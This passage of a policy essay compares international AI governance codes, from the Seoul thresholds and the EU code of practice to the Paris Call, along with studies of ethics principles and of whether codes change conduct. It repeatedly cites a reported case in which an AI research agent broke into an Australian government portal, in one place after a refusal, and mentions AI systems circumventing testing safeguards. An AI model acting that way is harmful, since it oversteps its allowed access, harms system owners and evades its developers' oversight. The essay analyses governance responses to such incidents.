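A company that sets its own threshold can set it at any level. Suppose three labs test whether their models can break into realistic copies of 100 government servers. Lab A will stop if a model gets into ten of them, Lab B will stop at 50, and Lab C will stop if the model gives attackers "a meaningful advantage". If a new model broke into 30 servers, Lab A would withhold it, Lab B would sell it, and Lab C would have to decide whether the advantage was "meaningful". All three would be keeping their promise. Nothing in the commitments would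 stop Lab A from raising its limit to 50 to match Lab B's.

Governments knew about this weakness. TVC News reported that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed at Seoul to work on common thresholds, which were supposed to be defined at the Paris summit.

### How thresholds fell off the agenda

The Paris summit did not define any. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* explains that "action" meant getting people to adopt AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that discussion of risk was "not so much deprioritised as excised". Companies' safety frameworks, the main product of the Seoul commitments, came up mostly at side events in hotels around the city.

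The summit's final text, which appears in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, only notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. About 60 countries and organisations signed, including China, India, Japan and the European Union. The United States and Britain did not, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). Britain told reporters that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, had warned in his speech at the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. If those were their real reasons, no redraft could have satisfied both, because the changes Britain wanted would have made the text harder for the United States to accept.

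Both countries endorsed the declaration this time, at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations did so in all, including China. The declaration is entirely voluntary, and India had organised the summit around access to AI, with safety as one of seven themes. Alongside it, several frontier developers and Indian companies promised to publish aggregate data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Both promises are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers have neglected. But the declaration did not revive the work on common thresholds that ministers had agreed in Seoul.

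### The European code and the law behind it

The European Union took up much of what the summits had dropped. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. The duties are broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice that sets out how to meet them. A company that refuses to sign must still show in some other way that it meets the duties.

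The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others could comment.

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Opening meeting | 30 September 2024 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 |
| Deadline in the Act | 2 May 2025 |
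| Final text | 10 July 2025 |

In the first draft, the experts named six types of "systemic" risk, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final text requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess only four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies may still have to assess other risks if they identify them in their own analysis.

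The final text of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under the safety chapter, each company still chooses its own limits, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but it must submit its reasoning to a regulator. It must define levels of risk by what a model can do, and send the AI Office a report on each model explaining why the risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. The company must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company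 has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a lot, because few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models.

The rules on reporting incidents are the most exact in any of these texts. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

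In the Medicare portal case, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. If the breach counted as serious, a five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the company emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to European regulators, who had no duty to pass it on to Australia. It is also doubtful whether the code covers a research model that OpenAI had never put on the European market. An Australian equivalent could easily copy the deadline, but it would also need to solve both problems.

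Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

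The Act's duties for these companies began on 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, that is €3 billion. If the Commission caught only one breach in ten, the expected fine would be at most €300 million. A company in something like a prisoner's dilemma would still cut corners if it expected to gain more than that from an early release, unless it feared losing customers or having to withdraw the model. So the strength of the European code depends heavily on how many breaches the AI Office can detect.

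### The Paris Call

The incidents of summer 2026 made frontier AI risks a top diplomatic priority again. In September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. They wanted mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

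Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its first signatories included six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society and research bodies, including Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero.

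The list of signatories soon changed. The version in Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. By 23 November Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The wording also changed. In the Canadian version, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The word creates no duty by itself, but of the four terms it matters most to anyone who wants proof that developers keep their promises.

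How much the signatories promised depends on the verb. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to have a way of shutting down any model operations they control. On other matters they promise less:

- They "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping the safeguards out of models that anyone can download.
- They "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring and of protecting their own researchers who report problems.
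- Together with governments, they "recognize the value" of sharing information about serious incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The commitment to outside testing is firmer than these, but so heavily qualified that it may not change anything. Developers will support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "consistent with existing practices". A company that keeps outsiders away today could say that this is its existing practice. Under the September call, testing would have been mandatory, and Finland and Norway signed both texts. The wording is most likely softer this time because the companies were signing too.

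Another, much tougher-sounding promise is to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. For a company selling in Europe, this presumably means complying with the AI Act. The promise requires nothing where authorities have set or recognised no such standards.

Governments promised to offer whistle-blowers confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. Russia and Iran dissented on this subject at UNESCO. The governments also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including when harm crosses borders.

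The shutdown commitment explicitly covers training and internal use, so it is more relevant to the Medicare portal case than the Partnership on AI's guidance was. It probably wouldn't have prevented the breach, because a shutdown switch helps only if somebody knows to use it, and OpenAI apparently found the breach only in a later review. Real-time monitoring would have been more useful, but developers went no further than recognising it as important.

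Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the call contains no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. That criticism seems right, but one commitment could improve the next text. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, governments will be able to compare different companies' models on the same tests, which they would need to do before agreeing on a common threshold.

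### Bridgetown and Manchester

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, as 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*. At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

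The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which is mainly a request for money. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it as urging governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of computer chips that several countries could share. They also sought support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, took this as a sign that the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The Secretary-General called at the summit for a global framework on AI risk.

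Capacity matters for safety because a country that can't test a model has to take the developer's word for how it behaves. A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, released the day before, had found that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison when asked in English but answer the same question in a creole, and a testing team in California might never find out.

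The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, went further than the Call to Action. Asked whether a frontier lab should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, she said yes. She also said that her government should be able to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). That is a good rule for systems a government has bought, but it wouldn't have helped Australia in June, because the agent came from outside. Her rule on compensation would be more useful for an agent like that.

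British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would call for humans to be able to intervene, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is prioritising this agreement over its own AI law, despite pressure from parliament.

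The G20 leaders meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). If Britain waits until then to introduce a bill, it will spend about another year without a dedicated AI law, and the compact may turn out to be as soft as the Paris Call. However, the G20 includes both the United States and China, while neither the G7 nor the Paris Call has both.

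### The duties that recur

The table leaves out Bridgetown, whose Call to Action is mostly about investment.

| Text | Outside testing | Sharing incidents | Threshold for stopping | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and G20 principles, 2019 | None | None | None | OECD tracks national policies |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Yes, alongside the company's own tests | Yes, without a deadline | None | Companies report on themselves |
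| Bletchley, 2023 | Testing, but not necessarily by outsiders | None | None | Nobody |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes, outsiders look for weaknesses | Companies "work toward" sharing information | Each company sets its own | Anyone who reads the published frameworks |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, with exceptions | Within two to 15 days | Each company sets its own and justifies it | European Commission |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | None | None | Nobody |
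| Paris Call, 2026 | "Where appropriate" | Signatories recognise its value | None, but a shutdown mechanism | National authorities, where they have set standards |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Not announced | Not announced |

Outside testing and incident sharing appear repeatedly in these codes, in stronger or weaker forms. Thresholds for stopping are much rarer, and so far no group of governments has set one for all companies. Competition is probably one reason, since a lab loses far more by shelving a finished model than by reporting an incident.

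Common thresholds are also technically difficult to set. Nobody has a well-tested way to turn "may help someone build a biological weapon" into a number, and a bad common threshold could give false comfort for years. That is a good reason to revise thresholds often, but a weaker reason to have none, because the companies that signed at Seoul have already accepted that they must choose limits for themselves.

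### Who stays out

The United States and China both accepted the G20 principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the New Delhi text, none of which sets specific duties for developers. They have not yet both accepted a text with detailed duties for frontier developers. China isn't in the G7 and didn't join the ministers' statement on thresholds at Seoul. Neither country was on the Paris Call's first list, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Companies have sometimes signed up when their governments didn't, as Zhipu did at Seoul and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris.

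Meta made the Seoul commitments but refused to sign the European code and did not join the Paris Call. Google signed the European code, which sets deadlines, requires reports to a regulator and is backed by possible fines, but did not join the Paris Call at its launch, although the Call requires much less.

Google signed the code under the AI Act but not the less demanding Paris Call, which suggests that companies don't stay away from codes mainly because of what they demand. The simplest explanation is that the AI Act binds Google whether or not it signs the code, and signing gives it a clearer way to comply, while the Paris Call offers a company little beyond good publicity. In Bridgetown, Macron argued that governments should make the Call's principles a condition of access to their markets, which would give Google and Meta a much stronger reason to sign.

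## How far the existing codes agree, and whose values they carry

Nearly every code described so far calls for safety, transparency and some form of human control. This agreement supports the argument for a single global code only up to a point. Premise 3 (that agreement on a usable text is possible) would be hopeless if the codes had nothing in common, but if they already agreed on everything important, premise 2 (that they don't supply a common rule) would be false and nobody would need a new code.

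### Counting principles

Researchers usually measure agreement by counting how many codes contain each value. The best-known count is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich (2019). They found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016, and sorted their contents into 11 principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84.

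Jobin and her co-authors concluded that a global convergence was emerging around those five principles, but most codes may not contain all five. At most 47 can, because only 47 mention privacy. The documents omit principles 112 times in total, an average of more than one per document, so it is possible that every code lacks at least one of the five.

Other researchers have repeated the exercise with different collections. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) found eight themes in 36 prominent documents and suggested that these might be the "normative core" of AI ethics. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines. For *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues sorted 200 documents from 37 countries into 17 groups of principles and published their data so that others could check the work.

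| Study | Documents | Share with a principle on safety or avoiding harm | Share with a principle on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin, Ienca and Vayena | 84 | 71% | 56% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 81% | 97% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 71% | 81% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 78% | 69% |

The figures for safety are fairly close, but those for privacy range from just over half to nearly all. Much of that difference probably comes from which documents the researchers chose and how they sorted them, so no single percentage is very reliable.

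The documents are also less independent than the counts suggest. Hagendorff's 21 include three reports from one institute and two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Drafters also copy from one another, as the G20 did from the OECD and the AAAI from ACM. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) asks whether the overlap is a deep consensus that different groups reached separately or a shallow one among people who had read the same papers. At least some of it is clearly shallow. Copying still matters under premise 3, since a government that copies a text has accepted it, but it is poor evidence that the text is right.

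Hagendorff offers another explanation for the overlap. The most common principles, such as privacy and fairness, tend to be ones engineers already have technical fixes for.

Recent comparisons of government policy find a similar pattern. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes different priorities in the European Union (individual rights), the United States (innovation and national security) and China (growth and social stability), but substantial agreement on transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) finds that national strategies consistently include privacy, transparency and trust, and that explainability and reliability became more common after 2020. Countries still differ on human values and on how much to involve the public.

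### What one word can require

These studies record whether a code contains a value, not what the code requires. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply to a bank for loans. In the first group 80 would repay, in the second 50 would, and the bank's system can tell exactly which people would.

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of equal size, and 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. One code defines fairness as giving the same answer to people who are equally able to repay, so the bank approves those 80 and those 50. Another code defines fairness as approving the same share of each group. To comply, the bank must refuse 30 people in the first group who would repay, lend to 30 in the second who would default, or do some of each. The second code forbids what the first requires, but a researcher would count both under "fairness".

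Real codes differ in similar ways. Corrêa and colleagues contrast a set of principles from New Zealand, under which fair AI does not unjustly harm people, with an Internet Society paper that links fairness to economic opportunities for all. A system that helps only rich customers but harms nobody would be fair by the first standard but not the second. They also cite a clash over privacy that Fjeld and colleagues found. A 2018 Chinese white paper accepted that AI could collect more information than people had agreed to give, while an Indian discussion paper called for the public to learn enough about AI to give meaningful consent.

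The codes that Jobin and her co-authors reviewed differ on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry are responsible for what AI does. They also differ on whether an AI system could itself be accountable. UNESCO's rule against giving AI systems legal personality is meant to prevent AI systems from being held accountable.

The problem is worse when researchers count keywords. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, searched principles from 29 countries for word patterns. Their pattern for fairness matches any word containing "fair", so a promise of fair competition between companies counts the same as a promise of fair treatment for defendants.

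Some variation is harmless. A hospital and a bank should probably mean different things by transparency, because patients and borrowers need to know different things. But an engineer couldn't work out what to do about the two groups of borrowers from the fact that most codes favour fairness. Premise 2 looks right on this point, since the existing codes agree much more on vocabulary than on rules.

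### When principles conflict

Whittlestone and colleagues think lists of principles have a more basic weakness. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should benefit humanity, because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. A principle starts to guide action when somebody decides what to do if it conflicts with another. People disagree about those decisions, so agreeing on a list of principles may only postpone the argument.

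One of their examples comes from the House of Lords committee that proposed a global code. The committee also thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. But some systems diagnose diseases more accurately than doctors and can't explain their diagnoses.

Suppose that an unexplainable system finds 95 of every 100 cancers, and the best explainable one finds 88. The Lords' rule would then mean missing seven more cancers in every 100. Most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate system. But a defendant whom a system has classed as dangerous needs to know the reasons in order to challenge them. So it would be a bad general rule to always put either accuracy or explanation first.

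Whittlestone and colleagues recommend working through cases like these and turning the results into standards. They also separate unavoidable conflicts from those that exist only because of current technology. If researchers build an explainable system that finds 95 cancers, the dilemma disappears. A code that settles a conflict caused by current technology should therefore include a date for reviewing that decision.

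They acknowledge that principles still work well as a checklist, and medical ethics has used four of them for decades. People also sometimes settle conflicts between principles. When security researchers find a flaw in software, openness is a reason to publish it and safety is a reason to keep it quiet. Google's Project Zero, which looks for such flaws, normally tells the supplier first and gives it 90 days to fix the problem before publishing. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach similarly balances the company's need to investigate against the authorities' need for a warning.

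Both solutions contain a number, and both came from a fairly small group of specialists. UNESCO's negotiators mostly left such conflicts for others to resolve. For premise 3, this means that agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on a usable global code, and most of the difficult negotiation over such a code has yet to happen.

### How many codes cover loss of control

None of these studies reliably counts the codes that deal with loss of control or catastrophic harm. Hagendorff reports that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discusses malevolent superhuman AI or existential threats. On a natural reading that is wrong, because his collection includes the Asilomar principles, one of which is about catastrophic and existential risks, and the 2016 version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which had a chapter on superintelligence.

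Corrêa and colleagues sorted their 200 documents by the time frame of the problems each addressed. About 47% dealt with short-term problems, 52% with both short-term and long-term ones, and 2% or slightly less with mainly long-term ones. A document could fall into the 52% by discussing job losses or the environment, so the share that covers loss of control could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

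A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, measures how thoroughly 21 laws, codes and company policies cover different risks. A text scores 0 if it ignores a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it has specific provisions, and 3 if it also has a way to enforce them. "Alignment and control" had the highest average of the eight categories, at 1.04, and long-term and existential risks averaged 0.67. On average, the texts do little more than mention loss of control. One person assigned the scores. The selection also favoured texts relevant to frontier AI, so a typical ethical code would probably score lower.

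The author also found that autonomous agents didn't fit properly into any of the study's 29 narrower types of risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, for which a language model classified more than 1,000 documents, has a related gap. The initiative's *Risk Subdomain* page lists security weaknesses among the risks covered by the most documents, and dangers from several AI systems acting together, as happened at Hugging Face, among those covered by the fewest. Most of the documents are American government texts, and the researchers warn that the model tends to overstate coverage, so this is only a rough guide.

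Of the codes examined in earlier sections, those that deal most directly with loss of control are mainly for frontier developers, such as the Hiroshima code and the European code of practice. The general codes from UNESCO, ACM and the OECD say much less about it. A drafter who built a global code from only the most popular principles in existing codes would end up with transparency, fairness and privacy, and could easily leave out loss of control, the risk that most worries many supporters of a global code.

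### Who wrote the codes

The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents in the study by Jobin and colleagues, or 40%, although the two countries have about 5% of the world's people. No African or South American country had a document of its own. The 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues read were only slightly more balanced. About two thirds came from Europe and North America, seven from Latin America, and one from Africa.

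These figures probably exaggerate the imbalance. Corrêa and colleagues could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so they would have missed any code published only in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. They also point out that people discuss AI ethics in other forms. For example, 17 of the African Union's 55 members had laws on data protection and privacy.

But the imbalance seems to affect what the codes contain. Only six of the 84 documents mentioned solidarity, which includes sharing the benefits of AI and protecting people who lose their jobs. Only one of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines dealt with hidden costs, such as the work of people who label data, and only the two IEEE documents discussed cultural differences. Research ICT Africa, in a set of principles that Tidjon and Khomh include, calls for protecting "individual and collective privacy rights" when data crosses borders.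 Most Western codes leave out collective privacy rights, which might matter a lot to a village whose health records go to a foreign company.

### The same principles in China and Europe

The AI principles of China and the European Union both include fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare eight principles from a Chinese government committee with seven requirements from the EU's expert group, and argue that the two use the same words for different aims.

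| Subject | Chinese principles | EU requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Reduce gaps between regions, upgrade all industries and prevent data monopolies | Protect individuals from discrimination by gender, ethnicity, disability and so on |
| Privacy | Protection from companies and criminals | Protection from companies and the state |
| Strength of the rules | Eliminate prejudice "as much as possible" | AI "must" be fair |

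Fung and Etienne trace these differences to history. In their account, wise rulers in Confucian tradition should guide society towards harmony, so the Chinese principles describe an ideal to work towards. European Enlightenment thinkers wanted to protect individuals from power, and twentieth-century totalitarian rule reinforced that wish, so the EU's text sets limits.

Fung and Etienne's comparison of the texts is more convincing than their explanation. They note that Japan has a Buddhist and Confucian heritage similar to China's but relatively low trust in its government, which suggests that recent politics matters at least as much as that heritage. They also cite surveys to argue that Chinese citizens readily accept state access to their data, but people may answer such questions cautiously where criticising the government can be dangerous. China has since passed a personal information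 law that places some duties on state bodies, though with broad exceptions.

Chinese scholars also look beyond their own government's principles. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examines Chinese academic papers on AI ethics. Of the 110 that refer to some guideline, more than half cite European texts, only 28 cite Chinese government ones, and 37 mention Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

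The difference over privacy is the hardest to overcome in a global code. Both sides could agree to a statement that AI should respect privacy, but they would disagree over a rule requiring police to get a court order before searching AI data.

### Whether universal codes export Western ethics

Critics charge that supposedly universal principles are Western liberal ones that international bodies expect everyone else to adopt. Younas (2025) sets out this debate in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*. Universalists want one set of principles everywhere. Relativists reply that each moral tradition may make sense only in its own terms, so outsiders should not judge it. Younas rejects both positions and wants people from different cultures to develop the principles together from the start. Fairness might then draw on Confucian harmony and Indigenous ideas of reciprocity as well as Western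 theories of justice.

He also thinks that fear of AI as a dangerous new species is largely a Western story, and that many other traditions see a powerful being's arrival as a moral test or a time of renewal. This may explain some differences in attitude, but an agent that gets into a government server does the same damage whatever its owner believes. Countries outside the West also worry about catastrophe, since China signed the Bletchley Declaration and Barbados hosted the UN's summit on AI safety.

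Younas finds deep agreement across more than 100 sets of principles, though this is his own reading and he gives no counts. His approach would probably produce a better list of principles than the usual process, in which a few experts write a draft and ask the rest of the world for comments. But he offers no method for deciding between traditions that still disagree after talking.

Defenders of universal principles have two good replies to the charge: an idea can be right wherever it came from, and governments don't always speak for their cultures. If an authoritarian state objects to privacy as a foreign value, its own citizens have the most to lose, and many of them may want the protection. These replies work best for the principles already on the list, but they don't justify the drafters' omissions, such as collective privacy.

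### Agreeing for different reasons

A code could also avoid the question of whose values are right by using principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair without giving up those beliefs. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, looks for such principles in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) because people will keep disagreeing about morality. He was writing about which values to build into AI systems, but the argument applies to codes as well.

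Gabriel takes this from the American philosopher John Rawls, who called it an overlapping consensus. A Christian and an atheist might both support religious freedom for different reasons, the Christian because God wants sincere faith and the atheist because the state should not judge beliefs. Gabriel suggests that human rights might be the basis for such a consensus worldwide, since people have defended them from within many traditions. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights in the 1940s, "on condition that no one asks us why".

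Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, in which each side accepts the terms only while it lacks the power to get better ones. UNESCO's Recommendation seems to be partly a consensus and partly a truce. Its rule that humans should answer for what AI does had wide support from the start. But Russia and Iran tried to delete the words on the precedence of human rights. That is a problem for Gabriel's suggestion, which treats human rights as the common ground.

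*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) argues that people from different cultures can sometimes agree on what to do even when they disagree about abstract values, and that cooperation doesn't require agreement on every use of AI.

A rule for the Medicare portal case shows why this is plausible. Suppose a code required a developer whose agent broke into a computer system to tell the system's owner promptly. A European lawyer, a Chinese official and a believer in Ubuntu could all defend the rule without giving up anything they believe. The lawyer could cite the owner's rights, the official could cite each country's control over its own networks, and the believer in Ubuntu could say that harm to one person harms everyone.

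Practical rules can still conflict with national laws. China's 2021 regulations on security flaws restrict people from passing details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. A Chinese developer whose agent got into an Australian portal might therefore be unable to tell the portal's owner everything it knew. This conflict is about national security and has little to do with Confucian values. Governments could solve it by agreeing on an exception for accidental break-ins, which seems more promising than negotiating a shared definition of privacy.

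This is the best case for premise 3. Even governments with very different values might agree on a short list of specific duties for frontier developers, but they seem very unlikely to agree on a detailed code for every use of AI.

### Four codes and the Medicare portal

The Medicare portal case is a good test of whether codes that use the same terms also set the same rule. The table compares four of these codes. The IEEE row combines the principles of *Ethically Aligned Design* with the design process in IEEE 7000.

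| Code | Before the break-in | After it | Who had to act | Who would have checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2021 | Prevent safety and security risks | Investigate the harm and provide redress across borders | Mainly governments | Each government checks itself |
| ACM, 2018 | Evaluate the risks thoroughly and stay out of systems without good reason to think access is allowed | Tell the people affected by a data breach promptly | Individual professionals | ACM's ethics committee, after a complaint about a named member |
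| IEEE, 2019 and 2021 | Ask the people affected what they value and turn the answers into requirements | Use the design records to trace the failure | The design team, if its employer uses the standard | An assessor, if the company hires one |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | Find, test for and reduce risks | Share information about the incident with governments and others | The company | Anyone who reads the company's report to the OECD |

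The break-in would be a failure under all four codes, so they agree on values, but they differ on whether the main failure was the American government's, the individual engineers', the design team's or OpenAI's.

Supporters of many codes can reasonably see this as a strength, because together the four codes cover nearly everything that went wrong. If everybody had followed the code addressed to them, an engineer would have questioned giving the agent internet access without the usual safeguards, and the design team would have built something to stop it after a refusal. If the agent had still got through, OpenAI would have told the Australian government soon after finding out, and the American government would have helped to arrange any compensation.

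The four codes are much weaker on timing, because none sets a deadline for reporting an incident. OpenAI could claim to have met the Hiroshima code's request to share information, because it eventually sent an email. A reporting deadline in days would have been more useful to Australia than the principles that all four codes share.

The codes are even weaker on checking compliance. ACM has the most formal procedure of the four, but it normally allows 180 days for a complaint, so the deadline for one about the break-in itself is 16 December 2026. A complaint about the slow notification could presumably be filed until March 2027, because the delay lasted until 10 September.

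An IEEE assessor would have seen the agent only if OpenAI had asked for an assessment, which is unlikely for an internal research model. UNESCO relies on governments, and neither the American nor the Australian government appears to have known there was anything to check until OpenAI's email.

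## Whether codes change what people and companies do

Premise 4 of the argument for a global code is that a code changes conduct. This is hard to test because an engineer who has read a code might have been just as careful without it, and a company can promise to do what it was doing anyway. The best test compares people who have a code with similar people who don't, and researchers have run such an experiment with the ACM code. They can't assign codes to frontier companies at random, so the evidence on companies is mostly scores for how well they kept their promises, plus a few cases in which keeping a promise came to go against the company's interests.

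### Developers with and without the ACM code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical cases to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Seven came from dilemmas that programmers had described on an online forum, and four came from an earlier study of business students.

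Each participant imagined starting work as a lead developer at a new company. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each case, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' choices in any of the 11 cases. In one case, the developer could copy work data onto a personal hard drive to continue at home, or stay late at the office. About 10% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the hard drive, compared with 11% of those who hadn't, so most evidently didn't need the code to make the right choice.

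Another case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars cut their pollution only when they detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) were willing to build software that would evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who hadn't seen it. The code apparently didn't improve decisions in this case, although there was plenty of room for improvement.

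The experiment has several limits. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the researchers measured only what the code adds to a general appeal. They asked people what they would do, which may differ from what people do with a manager waiting. The groups were also small, with about 50 people in each. If the code changed one in ten professionals' answers in a case where opinion was evenly divided, the difference would have reached statistical significance only about one time in six. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it could easily have missed a small one, and small effects matter in a company with thousands of engineers.

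Knowing about a real scandal seemed to make more difference than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen affair afterwards had agreed to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may be more cautious in general. But the result suggests that teaching engineers about the Medicare breach might do more good than giving them another list of principles.

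Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, told NC State (2018) that keeping the code up to date was still "an admirable thing for ACM to do". He asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

### Codes in other kinds of work

Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. A separate study of employees who work with computer systems found that codes did little to prevent hacking, sabotage and bank fraud. People's tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies to argue that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions.

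That claim is about codes alone, without other support. A University of Oxford page on the pitfalls of ethical codes gives the example of Enron, an American company that had an inspiring code but collapsed after massive mismanagement. According to the page, codes need institutional support, such as protection for whistle-blowers, and a culture that takes them seriously. Otherwise they can do harm, because staff may think having a code means they have dealt with ethics.

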